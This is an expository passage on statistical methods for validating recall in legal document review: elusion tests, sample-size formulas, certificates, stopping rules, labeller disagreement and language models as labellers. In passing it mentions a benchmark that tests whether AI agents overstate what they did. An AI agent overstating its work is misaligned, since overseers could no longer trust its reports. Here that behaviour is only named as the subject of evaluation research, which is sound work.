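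Repeating the test also gives a party more chances to pass by luck. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, describe a common routine in which a party draws an elusion sample and stops if the result is good enough, but otherwise uses the sample as training data, continues the review and tests again. Suppose the party stops as soon as a sample of 100 contains no responsive documents, while the true elusion rate is 2%. The chance of passing a single test is about 13%. If the extra review barely changes the elusion rate, the chance of passing at least one of five tests is about 51%.

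### Where 385 and 2,400 come from

Many validation plans specify a sample of about 385 or 2,400 documents. Both numbers come from the standard formula for estimating a proportion:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

In this formula, n is the sample size, e is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The proportion p is unknown, so statisticians usually set it to 50%, which requires the largest sample. For a margin of five percentage points, the formula gives 3.8416 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or 384.2, which rounds up to 385. For a margin of two points, it gives 2,401.

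The size of the collection hardly affects the sample size needed, unless the sample is a large part of the collection. For three million documents, roughly the number of emails in *Da Silva Moore*, correcting for collection size lowers the sample from 2,401 to 2,399, the number MSL used. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, describe an "odd fixation" on 2,399 in e-discovery. Under one rule, a party stops after reviewing 2,399 documents plus 1.2 times the number of relevant documents it has found.

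These margins apply to the proportion that the sample measures directly, which in an elusion test is the share of excluded documents that are responsive (the elusion rate). The two-point margin that the judge ordered in *City of Rockford* therefore applied to the elusion rate, not to recall. In an excluded set of 800,000, two points is 16,000 documents. The actual margin is narrower when the elusion rate is low. At a rate of 2.5%, a sample of 2,401 has a margin of about 0.6 points. That is still about 5,000 documents on either side, which matters much more to a party that found 10,000 responsive documents than to one that found 100,000.

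Recall is a proportion of responsive documents only, so the irrelevant documents in a sample do not help to estimate it. For a margin of five points on recall, the sample needs about 385 responsive documents. If 1% of the collection is responsive, the party has to label about 38,500 documents to find that many. A party that expects recall to be well above 50% needs fewer. At an expected recall of 80%, it needs 246 responsive documents, or about 24,600 labels.

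In an ACEDS article, Bat-Leah suggests choosing the size of an elusion sample by working backwards from a recall target. If a party has found 4,000 responsive documents and wants a recall of at least 75%, it can have missed no more than 1,333. In an excluded set of 100,000, that is an elusion rate of 1.33%. She assumes the true rate is about 0.65% and calculates that a sample of 1,078 documents can show it is below 1.33% if no more than seven of them are responsive. In her example, three are responsive, which puts recall between 83% and 99%. She estimates that measuring recall directly to within five percentage points would take about 5,000 labels.

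This is a better way to choose a sample size than copying a standard number, because it starts from the recall that the parties care about. But the saving is less impressive than it looks, because the interval is 16 points wide instead of 10 and the calculation again assumes that the reviewers made no mistakes.

### When responsive documents are rare

Low prevalence can make a recall estimate very uncertain even when the party follows the full *Broiler Chicken* protocol. Suppose another party also has a million documents, but only about 1% are responsive. Its validation gives these results:

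| Group | Documents | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 10,000 | 500 | 450 | 9,000 |
| Rejected | 40,000 | 500 | 5 | 400 |
| Unreviewed | 950,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 1,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 459 | 11,300 |

Estimated recall is 80%, close to the 78% in the first example, and the lawyer has again labelled 3,000 documents. But the interval now runs from roughly 64% to 89%, about three times as wide as before. Each responsive document in the unreviewed sample represents 475 others. Estimated recall would have been 76% if the lawyer had found five instead of four, and 83% if the lawyer had found three, so a single borderline label can move the estimate by more than three points.

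With small samples, the estimate also tends to be too high on average. Webber gives an example in which a search returned 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and missed 3,000 relevant documents among the 100,000 it did not return. True recall was 25%, but the average estimate from repeated samples of 100 documents from each group would be 31%. A sample of 100 unreturned documents contains three relevant ones on average, but about 5% of such samples contain none, and each of those gives a recall estimate of 100%. Webber points out that a party checking its own work can therefore benefit from using a small sample, which is less likely to include a relevant document that the search missed.

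Some parties try to label fewer documents by using a prevalence estimate from the start of the review. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a collection of 500,000 documents in which an early sample suggests that 2%, or 10,000, are responsive. After the review, a sample of 1,500 excluded documents contains 10 responsive ones, which suggests that the review missed about 3,290. By this estimate, the review found about 6,710 of the 10,000, a recall of 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%.

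Even this wide interval understates the uncertainty, because it treats the figure of 10,000 as exact. If the early sample had 1,000 documents, the true total could easily be anywhere from 6,500 to 15,000. The interval also depends on which figure the party holds fixed. If the party assumes it found about 6,700 responsive documents and lets the total vary, the same elusion sample gives an interval from 53% to 80%.

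The countdown method relies even more heavily on the early estimate. The party estimates the total number of responsive documents at the start, then reviews until it has found the target share of that number. Lewis and colleagues call this method seriously flawed. If the estimate is too low, the party can appear to reach a recall above 100%. If it is too high, the party may read the entire collection without reaching its target. The method also gives no interval for the recall the party achieved.

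### One random sample from the whole collection

A simpler method draws one random sample from the whole collection. An expert labels the sample, and recall is estimated as the share of its responsive documents that the review found. Every document has the same chance of selection, so the party does not need to scale up separate groups. The sample also includes documents that reviewers wrongly rejected, which avoids the main flaw of an elusion test.

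Oehrle's *Retrospective and Prospective Statistical Sampling in Legal Discovery* gives an example with 800 documents. An expert labels 120 of them as responsive, and the software had identified 80 of those 120, so recall is 67%. The margin of error is about eight points on either side, and it depends on the 120 responsive documents rather than all 800.

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend this method for most cases, especially when a party has used different review methods for different parts of the collection. In their example, about 25% of a million documents are responsive. A sample of 1,600 contains 400 responsive documents, of which the review found 350. Estimated recall is 350/400, or 87.5%, with a margin of error of about three points.

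The *Broiler Chicken* design is only slightly more precise than a single random sample with the same number of labels. In the first worked example, a single random sample of 3,000 would contain about 345 responsive documents and give a margin of error of 4.4 points, while the three separate samples give 4.0. In the example with 1% prevalence, the standard formula gives a margin of between 13 and 14 points for both methods. Dividing the collection into three groups helps little when responsive documents are rare, because the missed ones are still scattered across a huge unreviewed group.

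Separate samples do guarantee that the party labels 500 rejected documents, enough to show whether its reviewers made many mistakes. In the example with 1% prevalence, a single sample of 3,000 would include only about 120 rejected documents, of which perhaps one would be responsive. The party could also use the software's relevance scores to divide the unreviewed group further and sample more heavily where it expects to find missed documents. Webber notes that dividing a collection this way makes the estimate more accurate when some parts contain a much higher share of responsive documents than others.

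## What a sample can guarantee and how many labels it takes

The recall intervals in the worked examples are approximate. A statistical certificate is stricter because it sets a limit on missed items or on recall that holds with at least the stated probability, whatever the collection contains. That probability refers only to the random choice of which items to sample.

Webber left guaranteed limits of this kind for later work. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) derive them for any search that returns some items and excludes the rest, and prove how many labels such a guarantee requires. Their main results assume that every label in the sample is correct.

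### Returned items cannot show what is missing

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, without further assumptions, a party cannot use labels on the documents its search returned to put an upper bound on how many relevant documents the search missed. This holds even if the party has labelled thousands of returned documents.

A search can return the same documents, with the same labels, from two collections even if none of the excluded documents is relevant in the first and all of them are in the second. A method that uses only labels from returned documents must give the same limit for both. To be correct for the second collection, that limit must allow for every excluded document being relevant, which makes it useless for the first. Labelling more of the returned documents does not improve it.

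This matters for a common argument in court. In *Jim Hawk*, the judge decided against further review partly because few of the last 2,000 documents were relevant. A low rate in the last batch is evidence about the unread documents only if the software tends to put relevant documents first, which is often a reasonable assumption. Yang and colleagues make a similar assumption in two stopping rules that estimate recall from the software's predicted probability that each document is relevant. The rules depend on those probabilities being accurate, so that about 30% of the documents scored at 30% are relevant. If the software fails to recognise a whole category of relevant documents, it will give them low scores, and the recall estimate will be too high.

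### How many labels it takes to rule out missed items

A certificate therefore needs a random sample from the excluded set. Suppose the set contains *m* relevant items and the auditor samples 3% of it. Each relevant item has a 97% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all of them are left out is about 0.97 to the power *m*. For 100 relevant items, that is just under 5%. If the sample contains no relevant items, the auditor can rule out 100 or more in the excluded set with 95% confidence.

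For an excluded set of N₀ items, the number of labels needed is:

n = N₀ × (1 − 0.05^(1/m))

The table applies this formula to 100,000 excluded items. The last column gives the smallest average number of labels possible for any valid audit that almost always passes an excluded set with no misses.

| Misses to rule out | Labels needed if none is relevant | Minimum for any audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 300 | 95 |
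| 100 or more | 2,952 | 950 |
| 10 or more | 25,887 | 9,500 |
| 1 or more | 95,000 | 95,000 |

Ruling out even a single miss with 95% confidence requires labeling 95% of the excluded set, which defeats the purpose of sampling. Larger sets also require more labels to rule out the same number of misses. Ruling out 100 or more misses takes about 29,500 labels in a set of a million excluded items, compared with 2,952 in a set of 100,000.

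The minimum applies even to an audit that chooses each item based on the labels so far. Suppose an excluded set of 100,000 items contains no relevant ones, and the audit correctly passes it. Now suppose 100 of those items, chosen at random, are relevant instead. An audit that inspects 500 items has at most a 50% chance of finding any of them. If it finds none, its labels are the same as before, so it wrongly passes the set. To limit the chance of a wrong pass to 5%, the audit must have at least a 95% chance of finding one of the 100, which takes at least 950 labels.

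The number of labels needed is generally proportional to N₀/m, where N₀ is the size of the excluded set and m is the number of misses to rule out. In the example with 100 misses, a better sampling design can save at most about two-thirds of the labels. A good relevance ranking does not lower the minimum number of labels, because the guarantee has to hold even if the ranking is wrong.

If a party only needs to show that the elusion rate is below some limit, the size of the excluded set hardly affects how many labels it needs. A sample of 299 items with no relevant ones shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most 1%. For a limit of 5%, a sample of 59 with no relevant items is enough.

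These figures are the most favourable because they assume that the sample contains no relevant items. A good review can easily fail that test. If 50 relevant items remain among 100,000, the review is well within a limit of 100, but a sample of 2,952 has only a 22% chance of containing none. Dimm (2017), in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, likewise warns that "accept on zero" tests in e-discovery are likely to fail reviews with adequate recall. Their advantage is that they need far fewer labels than a recall estimate. The number needed is about 12 divided by the prevalence, or 1,200 at 1% prevalence.

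A sample with some relevant items still gives a limit, though a higher one. The auditor finds the largest number of misses that would produce a count as low as the one observed at least 5% of the time. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example at 97.5% confidence, using a sample of 300 from 70,000 excluded sentences. If the sample contains no relevant sentences, at most 853 are missing. The limit rises to 1,287 with one relevant sentence in the sample and 1,668 with two.

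### From missed items to recall

A limit on missed items may sound reassuring even when recall is poor. Suppose 1% of a collection of a million documents is relevant, and a certificate shows that the missed relevant documents make up at most 0.5% of the collection. The search may have missed 5,000 of the 10,000 relevant documents, so the certificate guarantees a recall of only 50%.

To certify recall, the auditor also needs the number of relevant items the search found. If someone has correctly labelled everything the search returned, the auditor can count them. Otherwise the auditor needs a second random sample, drawn from the returned items. Recall rises with the number found and falls with the number missed, so the auditor calculates a lower limit on recall from the lowest plausible number found and the highest plausible number missed. If each of those two numbers has at most a 2.5% chance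 of being a wrong limit, both limits are right at least 95% of the time.

In the example with 70,000 excluded sentences, the search also returned 30,000. The auditor labels 500 of these and finds that 100 are relevant, which suggests that the search found about 6,000 relevant sentences in total. The lower limit is 4,983. With at most 853 missed, recall is at least:

4,983 ÷ (4,983 + 853) = 85.4%

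If the excluded sample had contained one relevant sentence, the guaranteed recall would have been 79%, and with two it would have been 75%.

The *Broiler Chicken* protocol also samples both found and missed documents, so its results can support a certificate. In its first worked example, estimated recall was 78%. Dividing the 5% chance of error equally among the three groups of documents gives a guaranteed recall of about 71%. In the example with 1% prevalence, estimated recall was 80%, but the guarantee is about 58%. Both reviews would look adequate by the usual standard of 70% to 80% recall, but 3,000 labels are enough to guarantee 70% recall only in the first.

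### Why the output has to be fixed first

Every certificate requires that the search results be final before anyone looks at the labels in the sample. The calculation assumes the sample is a random draw from whatever the search excluded, and this is no longer true if the party changes its results in response to the sample.

In the first *Broiler Chicken* example, the sample of 2,000 unreviewed documents contained 50 responsive ones. Suppose the party adds those 50 to its production and uses the same sample again. The remaining 1,950 documents contain no responsive ones, so the formula gives an upper limit of about 1,230 missed documents in the unreviewed group. But the best estimate before the correction was 20,000 missed documents, and the party has recovered only 50 of them.

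The original limit remains valid if the party only adds documents, because adding documents cannot increase the number missed. To claim a better result, the party needs a fresh sample. It can use the failed sample to retrain the software, but not to certify the retrained version. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that even learning whether the sample passed or failed reveals something about where the misses are. A party that expects to make corrections should therefore set aside more than one sample at the start and keep the later ones unopened.

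A party can still choose among several versions of its results if it names them in advance. Suppose it is considering ten cut-offs in a ranked list. The simplest method is to divide the 5% chance of error equally among them. Limiting the elusion rate to 1% then takes 528 labels for each cut-off instead of 299.

If the party also fixes its target in advance, it can avoid this by testing the cut-offs in order. It starts with the cut-off that returns the most documents, moves to cut-offs that return fewer until one fails, and uses the last one that passed. Each smaller set misses at least as many relevant documents as the one before. The party can end up with an unacceptable set only if the first unacceptable set it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

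### Testing until the result passes

Repeated elusion tests give a party more chances to pass by luck. So does using one sample throughout the review and stopping as soon as estimated recall reaches the target. Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification*, warn that the resulting bias may be unacceptable when a party has to certify its results to a court.

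Lewis and colleagues show the bias with a simple example. Suppose every document in a large collection is relevant, and a party wants to find half of them. Before the review, it picks ten documents at random. It stops as soon as reviewers have found five of the ten, because estimated recall is then 50%. On average, true recall at that point is about 45%, and it is below 50% in 62% of cases. This happens because the party stops the first time the estimate reaches 50%, even when the estimate is too high by chance.

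Lewis and colleagues say that no statistically valid rule was generally available for continuous-learning reviews until 2021. They note that the US Justice Department's model agreement for antitrust cases covered only reviews with a separate training stage.

### Stopping rules that keep the guarantee

Lewis and colleagues solve the problem by deciding in advance how many of the sampled relevant documents the reviewers must find. Before the review starts, someone labels a random sample. The main reviewers then work through the collection as usual, and the review ends when they have found the required number of relevant documents from the sample.

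Suppose the target is 80% recall and the sample contains 14 relevant documents. The reviewers must find all 14. If they did so before reaching 80% recall, all 14 would have to be among the first 80% of relevant documents that the review found. The chance of that is 0.8 multiplied by itself 14 times, or 4.4%, so the party can be at least 95% confident that it has reached its target. With only 13 relevant documents, the chance would be 5.5%, which is too high. Larger samples leave room for some documents that the reviewers have not found:

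| Relevant documents in sample | Number to find | Average recall at stopping | Labels at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% | 1,400 |
| 30 | 28 | 90% | 3,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 88% | 5,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 15,800 |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 45,700 |

All of these samples give the same guarantee of 80% recall, but the review usually ends sooner with a larger one. The last few relevant documents can take a lot of reviewing to find, as Lewis and colleagues showed with a collection of about 161,000 news articles. For one topic, the worst of 100 trials with 14 relevant documents in the sample required reviewing 152,324 documents. A sample with 129 relevant documents required the least labeling in the worst case for that topic. But for a topic with a prevalence of only 0.24%, the smallest sample required the least labeling, because each relevant document in it took about 410 labels to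 find.

Lewis and colleagues treat recall above the target as a waste of money, and note that a party obliged to produce 80% of its responsive documents may not want to give its opponent 90%, though the opponent would prefer the higher figure. Small samples also have a disadvantage for both sides, because if the reviewers must find all 14 documents, one wrong label can make them review the whole collection.

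Another method comes from systematic reviews, where reviewers gather all the research on a question and must also decide when to stop reading. In *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020), reviewers first read documents in the order ranked by software, then read the rest in random order. After each random document, they calculate the smallest number of relevant documents that could have remained when random reading began if recall were still below the target. They then calculate how likely the random documents would be to contain so few relevant ones if that many had remained. They stop once this probability is below 5%.

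The number of labels again depends on how many misses the party has to rule out. In one of their test collections, the review had found 45 of the 47 relevant documents and left 5,029 documents unread. To show 95% recall, it had to rule out three or more misses, which takes about 3,180 labels if none of the sampled documents is relevant. In another collection, it had to rule out 13 or more misses among 3,369 unread documents, which takes about 690 labels.

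Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested their rule on 21 collections with a recall target of 95%. It missed the target in 3.3% of trials and saved 15% of the reading on average. Stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row saved 41% of the reading but missed the target in 39% of trials. The countdown method also missed the target about 40% of the time.

Another version treats documents already read in ranked order as though they were a random sample. It did slightly better, saving 17% and missing the target in under 1% of trials. But it assumes the ranking is at least as good as chance, so it does not give the same guarantee.

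The main rule runs a new test after every document, and Callaghan and Müller-Hansen did not prove that this keeps the error rate at 5%. In simulations that began below the recall target, the review stopped too early in close to 5% of trials, so the practical risk seems small. A party that needs a proven guarantee should still prefer the rule by Lewis and colleagues.

Simpler stopping rules remain common. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) reports that stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row gave recall as low as 53% at the fifth percentile, a risk it argues no systematic review should accept. Yet *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) found that 57 of 96 research reviews that excluded records automatically did not state how they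 had decided to stop.

Some researchers question whether recall should be the target. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) criticises rules that certify recall without considering the cost. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping when the review has met the user's need for information, and reports comparable results from far fewer documents. This approach suits research reviews that combine many studies into one estimate, because further studies may barely change the answer. It is harder to apply in a lawsuit, where a single missed email could matter more than thousands of others.

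### Tests that allow stopping at any time

A party may not know in advance how many labels it can collect or how many tests it will run. If it uses an ordinary significance test and checks the result after every label, it will get a false pass if it continues for long enough. Newer methods remain valid no matter when the party stops. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) explains them as a series of bets.

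Suppose an auditor wants to disprove the claim that at least 1% of a large excluded set is relevant. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on whether each randomly chosen document is relevant, at odds that would be fair if exactly 1% were. If the auditor bets as though the true rate were 0.2%, each irrelevant document multiplies the money by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each relevant document multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2.

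If the claim is true, the auditor cannot expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. An auditor who does reach $20 can therefore reject the claim with 95% confidence, however often they checked the total along the way. If the sample contains no relevant documents, this takes 373 labels, compared with 299 for a test with a fixed sample. The test is more flexible in return, because a single relevant document adds only about 200 labels, whereas it would make the fixed-sample test fail.

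Dimm's multi-stage test has a similar purpose. It avoids the bias of repeated accept-on-zero tests, and the number of labels it requires depends on the recall the review achieved.

Zhou and colleagues use betting for a different kind of audit, in which the auditor looks for weaknesses instead of drawing cases at random. They tested it on an AI system that extracted information about patients' lives from 81 clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. Their automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weaker categories. In a separate simulation, an auditor given the location of the weakness in advance could prove the weakness existed with as few as 15 to 25 cases.

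Passing a system is harder than failing it. The auditor must set a search budget in advance, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reliably pass the system before that budget is used. Even then, a pass means only that this auditor's strategy found no weakness. In their simulations, auditors using less effective strategies often passed systems that had a weakness. An auditor also cannot tell how common errors are overall from cases picked because they look suspicious, so limiting the number of items that could have been missed still requires a random sample.

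## Who labels the sample and how labelling errors change the result

A statistical certificate accounts for random sampling error, but it assumes that every label in the sample is correct. In practice, lawyers often disagree about whether a document is responsive.

### How often lawyers disagree

Some of the best evidence comes from a large Irish lawsuit. The administrators of a failed insurance company sued its former auditors for about $1 billion and had more than 300 million documents to search. They wanted to use Grossman and Cormack's continuous-learning software, and spent about €3 million testing it against a leading commercial product so they could defend their choice in court. The reviewers were barristers experienced in large reviews.

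The barristers worked in pairs, and each also labelled 10% of their partner's documents. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues report in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* that partners agreed on between 56% and 97% of the shared documents, depending on the category. Agreement also depended on who was in the pair. In the first category, one pair agreed on 89% of documents and another on only 56%, even though the two barristers in the second pair had received the same briefing and had discussed what should count.

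In five of the reviews, solicitors who knew the case well also labelled the shared documents. They agreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers agreed with each other. In category 5, the two barristers agreed with each other on 74% of documents, and the solicitors agreed with one barrister on 72% and the other on 69%. Adding a more knowledgeable lawyer therefore did not settle which labels were right.

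Some reviewers also changed their standard as they worked. In a four-person review, one barrister was still marking 97% of a batch as relevant when two colleagues' rates had fallen to 15% and 3%, and the fourth had already run out of relevant documents.

Grossman and Cormack argued in 2011 that few disagreements concern borderline documents and that most result from human error. The Irish tests support the first point. When partners in one category graded 2,396 documents on a four-step scale, they were at least two steps apart on about 20%. But Harbison and colleagues, who include Grossman and Cormack, found that a barrister who diverged from the others had often come to understand the category differently. Reviewers can correct mistakes by reading more carefully, but that doesn't settle a disagreement when a vague request has two defensible interpretations.

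Barnett and Godjevac (2011), two e-discovery consultants, found a similar problem when they compared seven groups of reviewers who had labelled the same documents. Agreement was low, and no group was clearly better than the rest.

### Why a careful review still scores below 100%

Agreement percentages can make reviewers look more consistent than they are, because the percentages include documents that both reviewers marked as not responsive. Suppose two lawyers read the same 1,000 documents and each marks 100 as responsive, with 70 in common. They agree on 940 documents, or 94%. But if the second lawyer's labels are the standard, the first lawyer's recall is only 70%, even after reading every document.

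This is close to what happens in practice. Grossman and Cormack expect a competent reviewer to find at most about 70% of the responsive documents, and the three studies they cite measured averages of 50% to 59%. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, who also worked on the Irish tests, conclude in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) that no legal review can reach 100% recall. They advise lawyers to be wary of providers who report recall close to 100%, and they consider 75% or more reasonably high.

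The usual recall target of 70% to 80% is therefore less lenient than it sounds. But you cannot tell from a recall of 70% whether the search missed documents or the labeller judged relevance differently.

One answer is to measure the recall of reading every document in the same way. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* that a recall estimate is valid only if the labels are independent of the review, and that even then it is useful only for comparing methods. They propose two ways to build blind judgments into TAR, so that a party can compare its recall with what it would have achieved by reading everything, and they illustrate both in the Irish case. For example, if an independent expert's labels show that TAR achieved 68% recall and that reading everything would have achieved 65%, then 68% is a good result, although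 it would look mediocre without the comparison.

This comparison suits the legal test, which is whether a search was reasonable. But it needs extra labels, because one person has to stand in for the ordinary reviewer and another has to judge the result.

### What the labeller must not know

Labelling is blind when the labeller does not know what the review decided about each document, as in the *Broiler Chicken* protocol. The party also has to hide any relevance score the software produced from the labeller.

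A labeller who knows the earlier decisions and tends to go along with them will make recall look too high, because they will accept too many of the found documents as responsive and miss responsive ones in the excluded set. In the first worked example of that protocol, deferring to the review in half the cases where the labeller would otherwise have disagreed would have raised estimated recall from 78% to 88%.

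Just knowing where the sample came from can also influence labellers. OrcaTec (2011), the e-discovery company where Herbert Roitblat worked, points out that when people are unsure about a document, how common responsive documents are and the consequences of each kind of mistake influence their decision. In an elusion test, every document comes from the excluded set, so the labellers expect to find few responsive ones, and the fewer they find, the better their own side's recall looks. Harbison and colleagues believe that these labellers apply much stricter criteria than they used during the review, whether they realise it or not.

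The Irish tests allow a partial check. O'Halloran and colleagues had ten barristers search 169,000 documents in ten categories, once with each tool. They planned to stop each search when fewer than 5% of documents were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200. For six categories, an independent reviewer then labelled a blind sample from every combination of the two reviews' decisions, including documents that neither review had found. For the commercial tool, the original barristers and a different pair also each labelled an elusion sample. The overestimates of 16 to 36 points that Forrest cites come from these tests. The table shows the commercial tool's estimated recall.

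| Category | Blind sample of all groups | Elusion test, original barristers | Elusion test, different barristers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 55% | 91% | 40% |

The original barristers' elusion tests gave higher recall than the blind sample in five of the six categories. Category 4 is the exception, perhaps because different people labelled the two samples and had different standards of relevance.

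Using different barristers did not reliably lower the elusion-based recall estimate, which fell in two categories and rose in three. An independent labeller is therefore not enough if they can still tell that every document comes from the excluded set. Vague category definitions make the problem worse. In category 6, which had no blind sample, the two elusion tests gave recalls of 98% and 100%. Harbison and colleagues explain that the definition was so ambiguous that labellers could justify rejecting almost anything.

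The exact size of these gaps is uncertain because the blind figures depend on one person's judgment, and the team's two papers give different blind results for the same category. For category 3, Harbison and colleagues report 88% instead of 69%, which would remove almost the whole gap.

Labellers should not see the software's reasoning either. In the Redgrave experiment on the opioid archive, an expert labelled 1,000 documents blind and found 73 responsive. Measured against those labels, recall was 88% for the AI review and 64% for the human team. The researchers then showed the expert the AI's explanations for 151 documents that it had flagged and he had rejected, and he changed ten to responsive. Keeling presents this in *Results Are In* as a benefit of combining human and AI judgment. Keeling is a partner at Redgrave, and the article appeared on the website of Relativity, which sells the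 AI tool.

Cameron objects that the researchers did not check whether the AI could also have talked the expert out of marking other documents responsive, and that they had no second expert to judge whether the AI had corrected him or merely persuaded him. Using the new labels to score the two reviews would also be unfair, because the AI had already flagged all ten documents. Its recall would rise to 89%, while the human team's could fall to 57% if the team had missed all ten. The blind labels are a better basis for comparing the reviews, even if some are wrong.

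### How labelling errors change the count

Labellers can make two kinds of mistake, and each has its own rate. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of relevant items that the labeller marks as relevant. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of irrelevant items that the labeller marks as relevant. If the true share of relevant items is *p*, then on average the sample will show:

observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

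Suppose 1% of an excluded set is relevant, and the labeller has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The labeller will mark about 1.8% of the sample as relevant (0.8% correctly and 0.99% wrongly), almost double the true rate. More than half of the apparent misses are false alarms. In an excluded set of 800,000 documents, the party would estimate about 14,300 missed documents when the true number is 8,000.

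Labelling errors distort the recall estimate mostly through false alarms. Suppose the review found 50,000 documents, of which 32,000 are relevant, and true recall is 32,000 out of 40,000, or 80%. Based on the labeller's results, we would estimate that the review found about 25,800 relevant documents and missed 14,300, a recall of only 64%. Without the false alarms, the estimate would be correct, because the labeller would overlook a fifth of the relevant documents in both the found and excluded sets, leaving the ratio unchanged. False alarms lower the estimate because the excluded set has many more irrelevant documents, so they add more to the count of missed documents than to the count of found ones.

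Even if the review had found all 40,000 relevant documents, estimated recall would still be 80%, because this labeller would recognise about 32,000 of them and wrongly mark 8,000 excluded documents as relevant.

If the party knows both error rates, it can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the example, this gives (1.79% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%), or 1%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

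The correction becomes unstable when *s* is close to *f*, which means the labeller can barely tell relevant items from irrelevant ones. If sensitivity is 30% and the false-alarm rate is 20%, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten percentage points in the corrected rate.

The correction also becomes unstable when relevant items are rare, even with a good labeller. In the example, a sample of 2,000 would have a margin of about 0.6 percentage points around the observed 1.8%. After the correction, the number of missed documents could range from about 2,100 to 13,900. That range assumes the party knows the false-alarm rate exactly. If the rate is really 1.5% instead of 1%, the same observed rate implies fewer than 3,000 missed documents instead of 8,000. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes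 about 1,500 correctly labelled irrelevant documents.

### Language models as labellers

A language model can label far more documents than a lawyer can. Researchers already use models to judge AI agents' work, for example in OverclaimBench, which tests whether agents overstate what they did. Labelling enough documents almost eliminates sampling error but doesn't remove labelling error. If the model has the error rates in the example above, the estimate will be 1.8% instead of 1% even if the model labels the whole excluded set.

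A party can estimate the model's error rates from a smaller sample labelled by people and use them to correct the model's results, but this may take more human labels than the model saves. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight language models that judged one another's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. It calculated how many human labels it would take to estimate each model's accuracy, either by measuring and correcting the judge's errors or by having people check a random sample of answers. Using the judge required fewer human labels in only six of the 56 pairings, and never did on a second set of 1,000 questions with images.

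An AI judge can be accurate overall but still of little use. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time, but GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would have done almost as well. Using Sonnet would have required four times as many human labels as checking answers directly. In the best pairing, GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B and reduced the number of human labels by about 31%.

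The formula that Choi and colleagues derive also applies to document samples. If 1% of the documents are relevant and a model has 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, a party using the model would need about 70% more human labels than it would without one. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, it would need only about a fifth as many as without a model. A party choosing a model to label an excluded set should therefore care most about the false-alarm rate. Both label estimates are optimistic because they leave out the work of finding enough relevant documents to measure sensitivity.

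Another approach is to let the model decide only the clear cases and send the rest to people. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, applied this to records of AI agents attempting tasks. They used human or other trusted judgments to find how many cases a model could decide while keeping its error rate below 10%, with 95% confidence. A small model they trained could decide 30% of the cases for agents using software tools and 59% for agents working on websites.

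The certified decisions were all rejections, where the judge had classed the attempt as a failure. Gan and colleagues focused on rejections because their data could support few certificates for approvals. Someone checking whether an agent finished its work would care more about approvals. The judge also needed enough evidence in the record. On one set of software repairs, where hidden tests decided whether the agent had succeeded, no model could judge the outcomes reliably.

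A 10% error limit is also far too loose for validating a document search. If a model rejected 800,000 documents and was wrong about 10% of them, it would have excluded 80,000 relevant documents.

The study also shows how related cases can undermine a certificate. Several attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated attempts. A standard calculation that ignored this let the judge decide 98% of one set of cases with an error limit of 20%. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the tasks, the error rate exceeded that limit 17.5% of the time, instead of the promised 5%. They then calculated the certificate by resampling whole tasks. This method is approximate, but the error rate exceeded the limit in at most 1% of simulated trials. Stricter methods with a full guarantee certified nothing on the real data. Legal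 collections could pose the same problem, because a model that misjudges one email may misjudge the whole thread.

### When the labeller shares the searcher's blind spots

The labeller's misses leave the recall estimate unchanged only if the labeller overlooks the same share of relevant documents in the found and excluded groups. That is unlikely if the labeller and the searcher find the same documents difficult. Suppose both fail to recognise relevant emails written in company slang. The search will exclude most of these emails, and the labeller will mark any that appear in the sample as irrelevant.

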